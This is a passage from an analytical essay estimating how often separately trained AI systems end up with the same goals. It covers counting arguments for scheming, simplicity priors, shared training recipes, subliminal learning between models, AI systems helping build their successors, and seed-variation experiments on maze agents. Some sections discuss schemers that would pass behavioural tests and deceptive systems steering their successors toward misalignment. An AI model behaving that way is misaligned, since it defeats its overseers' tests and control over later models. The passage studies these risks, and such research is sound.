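In three dimensions, the exact probability is the share of a sphere's surface that lies within θ of a given point, which is (1 − cos θ)/2. At 60° that is 25%, and the bound is 37.5%. The bound is loose here, but it shows how quickly matches become unlikely, because each added dimension multiplies it by sin θ. At 30°, sin θ is ½ and the bound is (½)ᵈ. In 20 dimensions that is 1 in 1,048,576, the same as the chance of tossing 20 heads in a row, and in 100 dimensions it is less than 1 in 10³⁰. If the arrows must be within 10° of each other, the probability in 20 dimensions is below 1 in 500 trillion.

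This bound fails if training pulls systems towards a particular direction. Suppose each system's weights are the sum of an arrow common to all systems and its own random deviation. In a space with many dimensions, random deviations are almost always nearly at right angles to the common arrow and to each other. If each deviation is s times as long as the common arrow, the cosine of the angle between two systems is close to 1 ÷ (1 + s²). With s = 0.3, the angle is about 23°, whether there are a hundred dimensions or a million. Two such systems would nearly always pass the 30° test, even though their chance of passing would be practically zero under the bound for evenly spread directions.

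### Why counting possible goals isn't enough

The idea that all goals are equally likely usually rests on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities unless there is a reason to favour some of them. A counting argument treats one group of possibilities as more likely than another because it has more members.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) disputes a counting argument for scheming that Carlsmith sets out. The argument is that many different goals, such as maximizing the number of paperclips, staples or happy people over all time, could give a system a reason to scheme, while a system that performs well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. The conclusion is that, because there are "more" possible schemers, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard algorithm for adjusting a network's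 weights, should be expected to produce one, other things equal.

Belrose and Pope show that the same reasoning can lead to a false conclusion. They take a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and almost every function that fits the 992 examples gives wrong answers on the other pairs. If training were equally likely to produce any of these functions, the network would overfit, doing well on its training examples and badly on new ones. In practice, such networks do learn to add. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that scored almost perfectly on the training data and no better than chance on new data, so overfitting networks do exist, but ordinary training rarely produces them.

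In the addition example, two networks chosen at random, with equal probability, from all the functions that fit the training examples would give the same answer to a new problem about one time in 19,999. Two networks that have learned to add agree on most new problems. But addition has a right answer that a network can learn from examples. A goal may be less predictable if the training data fit several goals equally well, as they did for the maze agent that could have been seeking either yellow things or lines.

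Belrose and Pope also object that the principle of indifference gives different answers depending on how you divide up the possibilities. It works for a coin or die only because people made the object to behave that way. A 2026 post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. A chord is a straight line between two points on a circle, and the probability that a random chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle depends on how the chord is chosen. Choosing the two end points at random gives a probability of 1/3. Choosing a random point along a radius and drawing the chord through it at a right angle to the radius gives 1/2, and choosing the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4.

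The chance of a match depends on how the options are divided, as an example from Carlsmith's reply to Belrose and Pope shows. A city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If two people each pick a restaurant at random, they pick the same restaurant one time in 1,101 but the same cuisine 83% of the time. If they each pick a cuisine at random first, they agree on the cuisine only a third of the time. Whether the restaurant or the cuisine should match depends on the purpose of the estimate. Counting restaurants doesn't show how people choose where to eat.

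Carlsmith doubts what he calls the strict counting argument, which spreads probability evenly, because SGD may favour some kinds of model over others. Suppose schemer-like goals outnumbered the rest by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. If each training step could halve the remaining options, 100 steps would be enough to overcome that ratio, and a large run has far more. He puts more trust in what he calls the hazy counting argument, which is that a system could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training avoids it.

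Belrose and Pope think the hazy version of the counting argument would equally have predicted overfitting. Carlsmith replies that it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had the evidence. If Bob can choose from 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses and goes golfing, we learn something about his taste in leisure but very little about where he eats. Likewise, SGD's tendency to avoid overfitting counts against scheming only if whatever makes it avoid overfitting also makes it avoid scheming. Carlsmith agrees that good direct evidence about SGD's inductive bias would matter far more than counting.

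The dispute over scheming doesn't settle how often goals match, since two schemers may have the same goal and two honest systems may have different ones. But the objection to assuming an even spread still applies, as does Carlsmith's point that a preference in one area may not extend to another. For example, training may reliably produce systems that can add and still leave their final goals to chance.

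Even if the principle of indifference were sound, it would not by itself give the probability that two systems' goals match. Suppose training could produce any of 1,000 goals, and an observer with no idea which gives each a probability of 1 in 1,000. If training always produces the same goal, two systems are certain to match, even though the observer doesn't know which goal they will share. An observer who thinks there is a 10% chance that training works like this, and a 90% chance that it produces all 1,000 goals equally often, should put the probability of a match at 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 10%. The formula requires the frequencies with which training actually produces each goal, and uncertainty about which goals it favours is not evidence that it produces them all equally often. The same problem arises when both runs share a training recipe that the observer doesn't know.

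Belrose and Pope also question whether there are distinct goals to count. They think that talk of goals describes patterns of behaviour, and they reject the picture of an AI system as an engine with a separate slot for its goal. In their example, a hospital system uses a language model to propose plans for operations and a second program to pick the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The system's behaviour depends on both parts, so "avoid lawsuits" may be a poor description of its overall goal. By the same logic, two hospital systems that use the same program to pick plans could pursue different things if different language models proposed the plans. If Belrose and Pope are right, an estimate should sort systems by what they do across many situations, which changes what the classes contain but not the formula.

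### If training favours simple goals

Some commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay think counting can work if one counts the settings of a network's weights rather than the goals themselves. The weights determine the network's behaviour, and many more settings produce a simple behaviour than a complicated one. For example, ten on-off switches have 1,024 possible settings. A goal that needs only three switches in particular positions results from 128 of those settings, while a goal that needs all ten results from just one. If every setting is equally likely, the first goal is therefore 128 times as likely as the second.

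Suppose, then, that the simplest goal has a probability of 1/2, the next simplest 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on without end. The match probability is

1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3

If possible goals are ranked from simplest to most complex, and each is half as likely as the one before it, two systems will have the same goal one time in three, even though infinitely many goals are possible. A weaker preference for simplicity makes matches less likely. The probability of a match is about 5% if each goal is 90% as likely as the one before it, and about 0.5% if each is 99% as likely.

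These sums allow only one goal at each level of simplicity, but it is more realistic to allow more goals at longer description lengths. There can be 2ᵏ goals with descriptions k binary digits long. If goals of length 1 have a total probability of 1/2, goals of length 2 a total of 1/4 and so on, with each total divided evenly among the goals of that length, the match probability is 1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + …, which equals 1/7. But if a system can perform well in training only when its goal takes at least 20 digits to describe, and the same pattern of probabilities starts at length 20, the match probability falls to about 1 in 3.7 million. A preference for simplicity therefore makes matches common only if systems with very simple goals can perform well in training.

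What counts as simple is also unclear. Carlsmith notes that the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. He also considers measuring simplicity by the number of weights a network uses to represent something, which avoids choosing a language. Belrose and Pope argue that if simplicity is measured in a language that gives likely goals short descriptions, then saying that simple goals are likely is circular.

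Carlsmith points out that if SGD selects very strongly for simple goals, and a schemer's goal can be almost anything, every schemer should end up with the simplest possible long-term goal. He uses "maximize hydrogen" as a stand-in for that goal and notes that the prediction would hold even for systems trained entirely on collecting gold coins. Two such schemers would almost certainly match if the same goal was simplest for both. But each network learns its own way of representing the world, so the simplest goal for one might not be the simplest for another.

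Carlsmith is sceptical of the prediction, and thinks this may be partly because he doubts that one can ignore the path SGD takes to reach a model. He also argues that a network may need only slightly fewer weights for a simpler goal. Suppose that a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could each become a goal. A label of 50 binary digits can pick out any one of them. If each digit takes one weight, the simplest goal would need at most 50 fewer weights than an average one, or one twenty-billionth of the weights in a trillion-weight model. If that difference is too small to influence training and nothing else favours particular concepts, two systems would end up with the same goal about once in 10¹⁵ times.

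A preference for simplicity could even make systems' goals more varied. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that "pick the goal randomly at initialization" is quite a simple specification. If training produced a design like that, all the systems would share it, but each would get its goal from its own random starting weights. Their goals would then almost never match, however strongly training favoured simplicity.

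### When chance can be set aside

One forum writer argued that the space of possible utility functions is so huge that the prior probability of a superintelligence having the right one for humans must be below one in a million. Someone replied that a realistic training process doesn't pick utility functions at random. It is likely to produce goals that correlate with the training objective, which should in turn correlate with human values. They doubted that this would raise the chance above one in ten, but thought it could be higher than one in a million with the right training setup.

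A commenter on *counting arguments in ai safety* starts from a far smaller number, a 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly to humans. The commenter then raises it to about 20% for a system that starts from a pretrained model and perhaps 50% after post-training, but admits to having made the numbers up. On this view, the estimate depends almost entirely on how one judges the effects of training. The post itself compares AI systems to animals. Only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of DNA that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs repeatedly.

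These figures are for a system ending up with one goal named in advance, which is much less likely than two systems ending up with the same goal. A system might have a one-in-a-million chance of sharing human values and a 50% chance of valuing human approval above everything else. Two such systems would match at least 25% of the time. A tiny probability for one goal suggests that matches will be rare only if every other goal that training could produce is just as unlikely.

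That gives a test for when we can safely ignore chance. If no goal comes up in more than one run in a million, the probability that two systems match by chance is at most one in a million. If the most common goal comes up in one run in a thousand, the probability is between one in a million and one in a thousand. If it comes up in one run in ten, two systems match at least 1% of the time. A looser standard might count two systems as matching if both are aligned or both are misaligned. With only those two classes, two systems drawn from the same distribution match at least half the time, so we can never ignore chance.

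Ignoring the probability of a chance match is therefore justified when the standard for a match is strict, there is good reason to think that no goal is common, and the resulting probability is too small to affect the decision. The number of conceivable goals is not enough to show that no goal is common. Repeated training runs could show that assumption to be wrong quite quickly. If any two runs had only a one-in-a-million chance of matching, a set of ten runs would contain a match less than once in 20,000 times, so a single match among ten would be strong evidence that some goals are much more common than that figure implies.

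## Identifying what the training runs have in common

The chance calculation treats each run's goal as a separate draw. Real training runs may share text, methods, targets and the AI systems that help carry out the training. Each shared factor can raise the probability that the goals match, but only if it affects which final goals training produces.

### How much a shared recipe adds

In the earlier maze example, recipe A produces one goal nine times out of ten, and recipe B produces the opposite goal just as often. Two runs end up with the same goal with probability 0.82 if they share a recipe, and 0.50 if each team picks its recipe by coin toss. The same calculation works for any number of recipes and goals.

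Let p_r(g) be the probability that recipe r produces goal g, and let E stand for the average over recipes, weighted by how likely developers are to choose each one. Two runs that share recipe r match with probability Σ p_r(g)², so on average

match probability with a shared recipe = Σ E[p_r(g)²]

If each run's recipe is a separate choice, each run produces goal g with probability E[p_r(g)], and

match probability with separate recipes = Σ (E[p_r(g)])²

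The average of a square minus the square of the average is the variance, so

gain from sharing = Σ Var[p_r(g)]

The gain is the variance of each goal's probability across recipes, added up over all the goals. In the example, each goal's probability is 0.4 above or below its average of 0.5, so its variance is 0.16. The variances of the two goals add up to 0.32, which is the difference between 0.82 and 0.50.

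Sharing a recipe does not always make two runs more likely to end up with the same goal. If recipes A and B both gave the two goals probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, two runs would match 82% of the time whether or not they used the same recipe. The same applies to anything every developer does, such as training by gradient descent. It may make goals very alike, but its effect is already included in each goal's overall probability, and therefore in the chance figure. Adding it as a shared cause would count it twice.

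Developers rarely share a whole recipe. The gain from sharing one feature is the variance of each goal's probability across versions of that feature, after averaging over everything else. Suppose a recipe combines one of two bodies of text with one of two post-training methods, all equally likely, and goal 1 has these probabilities, with goal 2 making up the rest:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
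| Text X | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Text Y | 0.85 | 0.05 |

Changing the text moves the average probability of goal 1 only from 0.55 to 0.45. If two developers pretrain on identical text but share nothing else, their match probability is therefore only 0.005 higher than if they had nothing in common. Sharing the method instead adds 0.32.

Features can also matter only in combination. For example, text X with method A and text Y with method B might always produce goal 1, while the other two pairings always produce goal 2. If all four pairings were equally common, knowing only that two runs shared a text, or only that they shared a method, would not make a match more likely, but knowing that they shared both would make it certain.

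The direct way to measure a feature's effect is to train many models that differ only in that feature and count how often each goal appears. That would be very expensive with the largest models, so most of the evidence comes from arguments about how developers behave, from public documents and from experiments on smaller models.

### Hubinger's reasons for expecting similar systems

In 2020, Hubinger gave five reasons to expect advanced AI systems to resemble one another:

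1. Training the first advanced system will take far more computing power than running it, so its owner will run many copies and fine-tune them for new tasks instead of training new systems.
2. Training a rival will be so expensive that most organisations will buy or license the first system.
3. Those that do compete, such as governments that don't want to depend on another country's AI, will copy what has already worked, because a failed run costs so much.
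4. Developers will use the first system to help build later ones, which will then tend to be aligned or misaligned in the same way.
5. By the time training is cheap enough for less careful newcomers, the leading systems will be so far ahead that the newcomers' systems won't pose much danger.

Shah objects to the first three reasons on the grounds that systems will share algorithms but not fine-tuning data. Another commenter, who expects "homogeneous learning algorithms, heterogeneous trained models", thinks someone will always repeat an expensive training run once people have seen it work, and that fine-tuning can produce more or less a different model. A further objection is that a competitor might copy whatever makes a system capable and skimp on alignment. Hubinger answers that anyone building an AI system will want it aligned, and that copying the existing method is the easiest and safest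 way to try.

One commenter supports Hubinger with a comparison to military aircraft. Almost every plane in the First World War was a slow, cloth-covered biplane, and almost every plane in the Second was a metal-skinned monoplane. Others reply that how much similarity you find depends on what you compare, since vehicles as a whole vary widely, and that the Manhattan Project developed two bomb designs at once because nobody knew which would work better. The aircraft comparison is also weak evidence about goals, because similar machines can serve opposing sides, as the Spitfire and the Messerschmitt 109 did.

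Hubinger gives separate reasons for expecting misaligned goals in particular to be alike. Copies of one system have the same goals. A deceptive system that helps build its successor can influence the successor to be misaligned in the same way. Fine-tuning mostly preserves whatever goals a system already has. Even if developers train from scratch, the same basic training process should usually lead to similar wrong goals, because its inductive biases favour goals that are simplest or fastest to compute.

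Only this last reason applies to two runs that share no weights and no AI assistance. Hubinger thinks that if systems fail to learn the intended goal, the goals they learn instead would look random to people but differ little between runs, because a training process's inductive biases matter more than its randomness. He was replying to a commenter who had assumed the goals would be random. The maze agents of Ramanauskas and Şimşek are evidence against his view as a general rule, because their preferences could change with the random seed alone, but they were tiny compared with the systems he has in mind.

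The licensing prediction has done badly so far. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026), six developers had models in the top tier of a leaderboard based on human votes in March 2026. Anthropic led with a rating of 1,503, followed by xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had 1,424. Under the standard formula for such ratings, that 79-point gap means voters would prefer the top model to the sixth only about 61% of the time. Hubinger could reply that none of these is yet the first advanced system in his sense, and that later runs may cost too much for so many competitors. But rivals had stayed close to the leader up to March 2026, which also gives little support to his expectation that latecomers will be too far behind to matter.

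The leaderboard shows that several developers run their own training, so how similar their systems are depends on what those training runs have in common. Similar ratings on the leaderboard are not evidence of similar goals.

### Overlapping pretraining data

Pretraining text could influence a model's final goal by determining which characters the model learns to play. If the persona account described earlier is right, post-training might often select a character that is common in that text.

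The proportion of text that two developers share is a poor measure of this effect. CoinRun agents trained on two sets of levels that were 98% identical still tended to learn different goals. If pretraining works in a similar way, a small amount of text directly about what an AI system should want could matter more than everything else the developers have in common.

Researchers can test this with families of small, openly released language models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) uses two such families. The PolyPythia models are trained on the same text, in the same or a different order, and the DataDecide OLMo models are trained on different collections of text. Giving such models the same post-training and then comparing them would isolate the effect of the text.

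It is worth checking that the models differ as labelled. Tang and colleagues found that some PolyPythia models released as having different starting weights had the same ones, and they had to retrain two models to get the comparison they wanted. A mistake like this would lead researchers to overestimate how similar models trained from different seeds are.

### Copied methods and written specifications

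Developers who copy one another's methods may copy a training objective along with its flaws, or inductive biases that favour the same unintended goal. Behaviour specifications, which describe how developers intend their models to behave, are the most accessible public evidence of what developers aim for. Few developers had published a detailed one by November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) listed none for Google DeepMind's Gemini, Meta's Llama, xAI's Grok, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

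This may change, at least in Europe. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that developers who sign the European Union's code for general-purpose AI commit to providing a model specification. This pushes them to write down their intentions, which can still differ between developers.

The two best-known documents come from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the company building on the model, then the user's, then default guidelines and finally text from untrusted sources. OpenAI has placed the document in the public domain, so any rival may copy it.

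Anthropic's first constitution for Claude, from 2023, brought another developer's rules into Claude's training. *Living constitutions* (2026) traces its short rules to the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and the rules that DeepMind wrote for its chatbot Sparrow. Anthropic used these principles in training through automated feedback, which *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) describes as rewarding outputs that fitted the text and penalising those that didn't.

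Anthropic replaced this constitution in January 2026 with a 79-page one. According to *Living constitutions*, the new document emphasises good judgement over rigid rules and appeals to broad values such as wisdom and virtue. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes OpenAI's specification as more detailed, with specific rules and examples of the responses OpenAI wants. Judging by these documents, the two developers have chosen rather different ways to shape a model.

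Developers' prohibitions may overlap more than their training methods. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan cites OpenAI's rule that its models should never generate sexual content involving minors and Anthropic's rule that Claude should avoid drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions. Each developer could adopt the other's rule without changing much else. But prohibitions limit how a system pursues its goals without determining what those goals are, so two systems can obey the same long list of prohibitions and still have quite different goals.

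A specification is a shared cause of goals only if training makes models follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84% on Anthropic's constitution, while GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's specification. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* used an automated auditor to look for violations in adversarial scenarios and found lower violation rates in newer models. The rate against Anthropic's constitution fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. Against OpenAI's specification, it fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2.

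If this trend continues, differences between models should depend more on differences between the documents and less on shared pretraining text. However, these tests measure behaviour, and a schemer would follow the rules too. The documents also leave many choices open. *Stress-Testing Model Specs* found contradictions and ambiguities in existing specifications by posing dilemmas to twelve leading models. One query, as Anthropic summarises it, sets "social equity" against "business effectiveness". Two models trained on the same document may answer such a question differently if the document doesn't settle it.

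To separate the effect of the specification from everything else, a developer could post-train one pretrained model on two specifications, using several seeds for each. The developer would then compare how much the resulting models differ between specifications with how much they differ between seeds.

### A common target

Two developers who never copied each other might still aim for the same thing, such as a system that shares human values. If each independently succeeds with probability s, both succeed with probability s², in which case their systems have the same goals. If s is 60%, the probability of a match is therefore at least 36%.

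Developers' success at alignment may depend on a shared cause, such as how hard the problem is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is easy, in which case each of two developers succeeds 90% of the time, and a 50% chance that it is hard, in which case each succeeds 10% of the time. Each developer's overall chance of success is 50%, but both succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 41%, compared with 25% if their successes were independent. This correlation would arise even if their training recipes had nothing in common.

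Two systems that each approximately match the same target can still disagree with each other. If each agrees with human judgement on 98% of questions with two possible answers, they must agree with each other on at least 96%. They would agree on just over 96% (0.98² + 0.02²) if their errors were unrelated, and on 100% if they made exactly the same errors. One commenter on a forum post about aligning systems by different methods thinks such systems would have no reason to fight, because they would differ only on obscure cases and on predictions about the very distant future. Another worries that each system might see the other as an enemy. As in the clinic example, even a few disagreements could matter a great deal if one system gained full control.

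Two developers who both aim for "human values" may also be giving their systems different targets, because people disagree and each developer has to choose whose judgements to train on. Similarly, an instruction to serve the user refers to different people for different systems. An evaluator should spell out these differences before treating two targets as the same.

### Training on another model's outputs

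Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher expresses a preference in those outputs, the student may learn to imitate it. Alex Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that the student can still pick up the preference even when developers remove every reference to it from the outputs. They called this effect subliminal learning.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard subliminal learning experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls and ask it to continue short lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers in the right format, then train a student model on the rest. The student starts as the same model as the teacher, but without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal after training, the student often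 names the owl, and it may mention owls in answers to everyday questions.

A common starting model matters because the student can approach the teacher's outputs by changing its weights in the way the teacher's weights changed. Suppose both begin with weights θ, and the teacher's weights then shift by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output shifts by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes a small training step to reduce its squared error on that input, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this direction and Δ is

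Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

which is never negative. Whatever the input, the step therefore never takes the student away from Δ, to a first approximation, and it usually takes the student some way towards it. The input can be a list of numbers while Δ includes a liking for owls. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and most of the gap between its outputs and the teacher's has nothing to do with owls, so the guarantee fails.

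This explains why Cloud and colleagues could transfer preferences between copies of one model but not between models with independent starting weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a more detailed mechanism in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that telling the teacher to love an animal has much the same effect as adding a single fixed vector to its internal activity. The student learns a similar vector because it helps predict the teacher's numbers. The vector's effect on the numbers is specific to that model, so a different model gets little or no help from learning its own vector for the same animal. In one comparison, steering OLMo towards a trait made it worse at predicting number lists from a version of Qwen with the same trait.

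More recent experiments have found some transfer between different models, but it is usually much weaker. Tang and colleagues trained students on number lists from teachers that liked a particular animal, and trained control students on lists from teachers without the preference. For each pairing of small Pythia models, they counted the students that favoured the animal more than every control did:

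| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in probability of naming the animal, among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Changing the order of the training text removed most of the effect, even when the models had the same starting weights and the same text. Sharing a finished pretrained model therefore helps more than sharing the weights from before pretraining. Tang and colleagues also caution that the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

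The result depends on what the student learns from. In another method, the student writes text and the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next token. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. But when Tang and colleagues removed animal names from a version of the calculation, there was almost no transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. Most of the preference had apparently passed through the higher probability the teacher gave to the animal's name. A developer who has only a rival's text can't use this method, because it requires the teacher's probabilities.

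Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights, and the addition's rank limits how many independent directions the change can take. Nief and colleagues found most transfer at middling ranks and none when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues dispute this interpretation. After tuning the learning rate separately for each rank, they found the most transfer at the lowest ranks. With 25,800 number lists, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with only 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights could also transfer the preference, but it took far more data.

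Nief and colleagues also found that the student's preference can depend heavily on context. They fine-tuned a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, under an instruction that introduced the student as ChatGPT. The student then mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals when given the same instruction, but in only 13.0% without it, close to the original 8.9%. A tendency that depends this much on the instruction is a poor candidate for a final goal.

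Subliminal learning is therefore a plausible way for one developer's successive models to pick up the same quirks, especially if the developer fine-tunes the same pretrained model each time. It is weaker evidence that rival developers' models will share goals. A developer can check whether a teacher's outputs have passed a preference on to a student by training a control student on outputs from a teacher without that preference, as these studies did, and testing both students under several different instructions.

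### AI systems that help build their successors

Hubinger's expectation that AI systems would help to build later ones has held up better than his prediction about licensing. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, suggests each version of Claude could eventually build the next without human involvement. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet and isn't inevitable.

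A model could write most of the code used to train its successor without choosing the successor's goals. A few lines that determine which answers are rewarded could have a large effect on those goals, while thousands of lines that move data between computers may have none. Feng and colleagues list more direct channels. Language models already write training data, filter pretraining text, label which of two answers is better and judge other models' outputs. A model's preferences could affect its successor through any of these tasks, whether or not the model intends it.

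This route mainly makes successive models from the same developer resemble each other. Suppose each model keeps its predecessor's goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise gets a new one that matches no earlier goal. Neighbouring generations then match 90% of the time, but models five generations apart match only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). This process doesn't by itself make rival developers' models more alike, but it would if both developers used the same AI system for training data or grading, because that system's preferences would then reach both families of models.

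A developer could test whether AI assistance affects a successor's goals by training the same successor with help from different AI systems, or with people doing the most sensitive work, and comparing the results. Without such a test, the share of code that AI systems write is weak evidence about how likely separately trained systems are to end up with the same goals.

### Convergence through competition

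*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes how systems can reach similar goals after training, even if they start with nothing in common. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above the human level, usually has a reason to keep its goals as they are, but Miller and colleagues argue that this can change if other agents can see those goals.

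In one example, an AGI promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, it gains nothing by rewarding her. Alice foresees this and treats it badly. If the AGI first changes its utility function so that it would hate to break its word, and Alice can see the change, she has a reason to trust it. The AGI then does better even by its old goals. Such a change makes sense only if the AGI expects to do better under its current utility function, which usually requires that it cares how others treat it and that they can at least partly observe what it values.

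Suppose many such AGIs compete. Each gives a fraction p of the weight in its utility function to influencing other agents, for instance by being a loyal ally or a poor target for blackmail. The remaining 1 − p goes to its other goals. Every day each AGI meets another at random, and an AGI with a higher p gets more resources from the encounter. If those with slightly fewer resources die out, every survivor has to keep raising p until it is close to 1. If a single utility function is best at winning resources, all the survivors end up with utility functions very close to it.

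The argument depends on four conditions. Many AGIs must compete for limited resources they need to survive. Being slightly less competitive than nearby rivals must be fatal. All of them must have access to the same technology, since an AGI with an advantage could keep its old goals and still survive. And they must fail to agree on limits to the competition. Miller and colleagues stress that convergence is only a possibility even if all four conditions hold.

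Convergence could undermine itself, because AGIs that share a goal they can pursue together will find it easier to cooperate, and the fourth condition may then fail. But if each AGI wants its own survival, their goals are indexical (each is about a different AGI), and they remain rivals.

This route adds very little to the probability that two training runs today produce the same goals. It requires systems that can rewrite their own goals and let others verify the change, which Carlsmith considers a strong assumption even for systems somewhat more capable than humans. It also takes time, because competition has to remove the systems that don't adapt. It is more relevant to the goals that might survive a long rivalry between powerful systems than to the goals those systems first acquire.

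Competition can also leave a mixture of goals. Miller and colleagues imagine aggressive and passive AGIs, in which an aggressive one does best against a passive one and two aggressive ones do worst. Suppose, for illustration, that an aggressive AGI gains 10 against a passive opponent and 0 against an aggressive one, while a passive AGI gains 6 against a passive opponent and 2 against an aggressive one. If a fraction a of the AGIs are aggressive, the two types do equally well when 10(1 − a) = 6(1 − a) + 2a, which gives a = 2/3. Neither type then drives out the other, and two AGIs picked at random from a large population have the same type (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 56% of the time.

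## Measuring how much goals vary when only the random seed changes

To see most directly how much chance determines a system's goal, researchers train the system again with the same recipe and a new random seed, then compare what the two systems choose. Any difference between them must come from chance.

The comparison is informative only in situations where training didn't determine which goal to pursue, such as the earlier maze with a yellow gem and a red line. Researchers also have to check that both systems are still competent in those situations.

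The measured variation depends on which random choices the new seed changes. If researchers repeat only the post-training, every system starts from the same pretrained model, so the experiment misses any differences a second pretraining run would have caused. On average, it will therefore underestimate how much goals vary between fully separate runs.

Among runs of one recipe that differ only in random seed, the share of pairs with the same goal estimates Σ p_r(g)², the probability that two systems trained with that recipe end up with the same goal. If these runs often end up with different goals, systems from developers who choose their recipes separately should, on average, match no more often than these runs do.

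### Maze agents that differ only in their seed

The maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues seemed to show that the seed hardly matters. Their agents, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in several runs with different seeds.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a flaw in the pictures the agents received. The software shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64, which made the line vanish about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. An agent can't choose a line it can't see, so its preference for the gem was weaker evidence than it seemed. They redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends. These changes cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes, and they then trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes.

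In most conditions, the researchers trained 100 agents, each with a different seed. The seed set the agent's starting weights and the mazes it trained in. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes, each containing two objects, and recorded how often the agent reached one object before the other. An agent may walk over one object on its way to the other, so even a strong preference won't produce a score of 100%. When they placed an invisible object in mazes with a yellow line, an agent stepped on the invisible object before reaching the line about 20% of the time. They therefore treated reaching an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference.

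The measure of competence was the average number of steps an agent took to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. If two agents both take about 4 steps but go to different objects, they have similar skill but different preferences.

Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem, although several equally competent agents had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, others still preferred the gem, and most remained competent. With a blue line, some agents lost their competence.

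The agents' apparent preference for shape or colour came largely from an arbitrary choice between two ways of detecting yellow. Each picture reaches the agent as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is strong in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either. If it relies on the red grid, a green line on a black background is invisible, while a yellow gem stands out. If it relies on the green grid, the green line and the gem are equally bright, so it may choose between them by shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that red and green lines gave different results at first because the mazes' background textures favoured some colours. On plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike.

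To test this explanation, they gave 100 agents a choice between a red line and a green line on a black background. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. How much an agent favoured green over red explained 56% of the variation in how much it favoured a yellow gem over a red line (R² = 0.56), which is a strong relationship but leaves 44% unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as though it had learned something about both shape and colour.

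Another result doesn't fit the explanation well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line shows up in only one grid, so the researchers expected no goal misgeneralisation. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, these agents also split roughly evenly between the two. The researchers say they can't explain this.

To look for rare outcomes, they also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. With more than 11,000 measurements to search, they were likely to find an agent that was unique in some respect. But each test covered 1,000 mazes, so measurement error can't account for a strong preference. That agent differed from the other 511 only in its seed.

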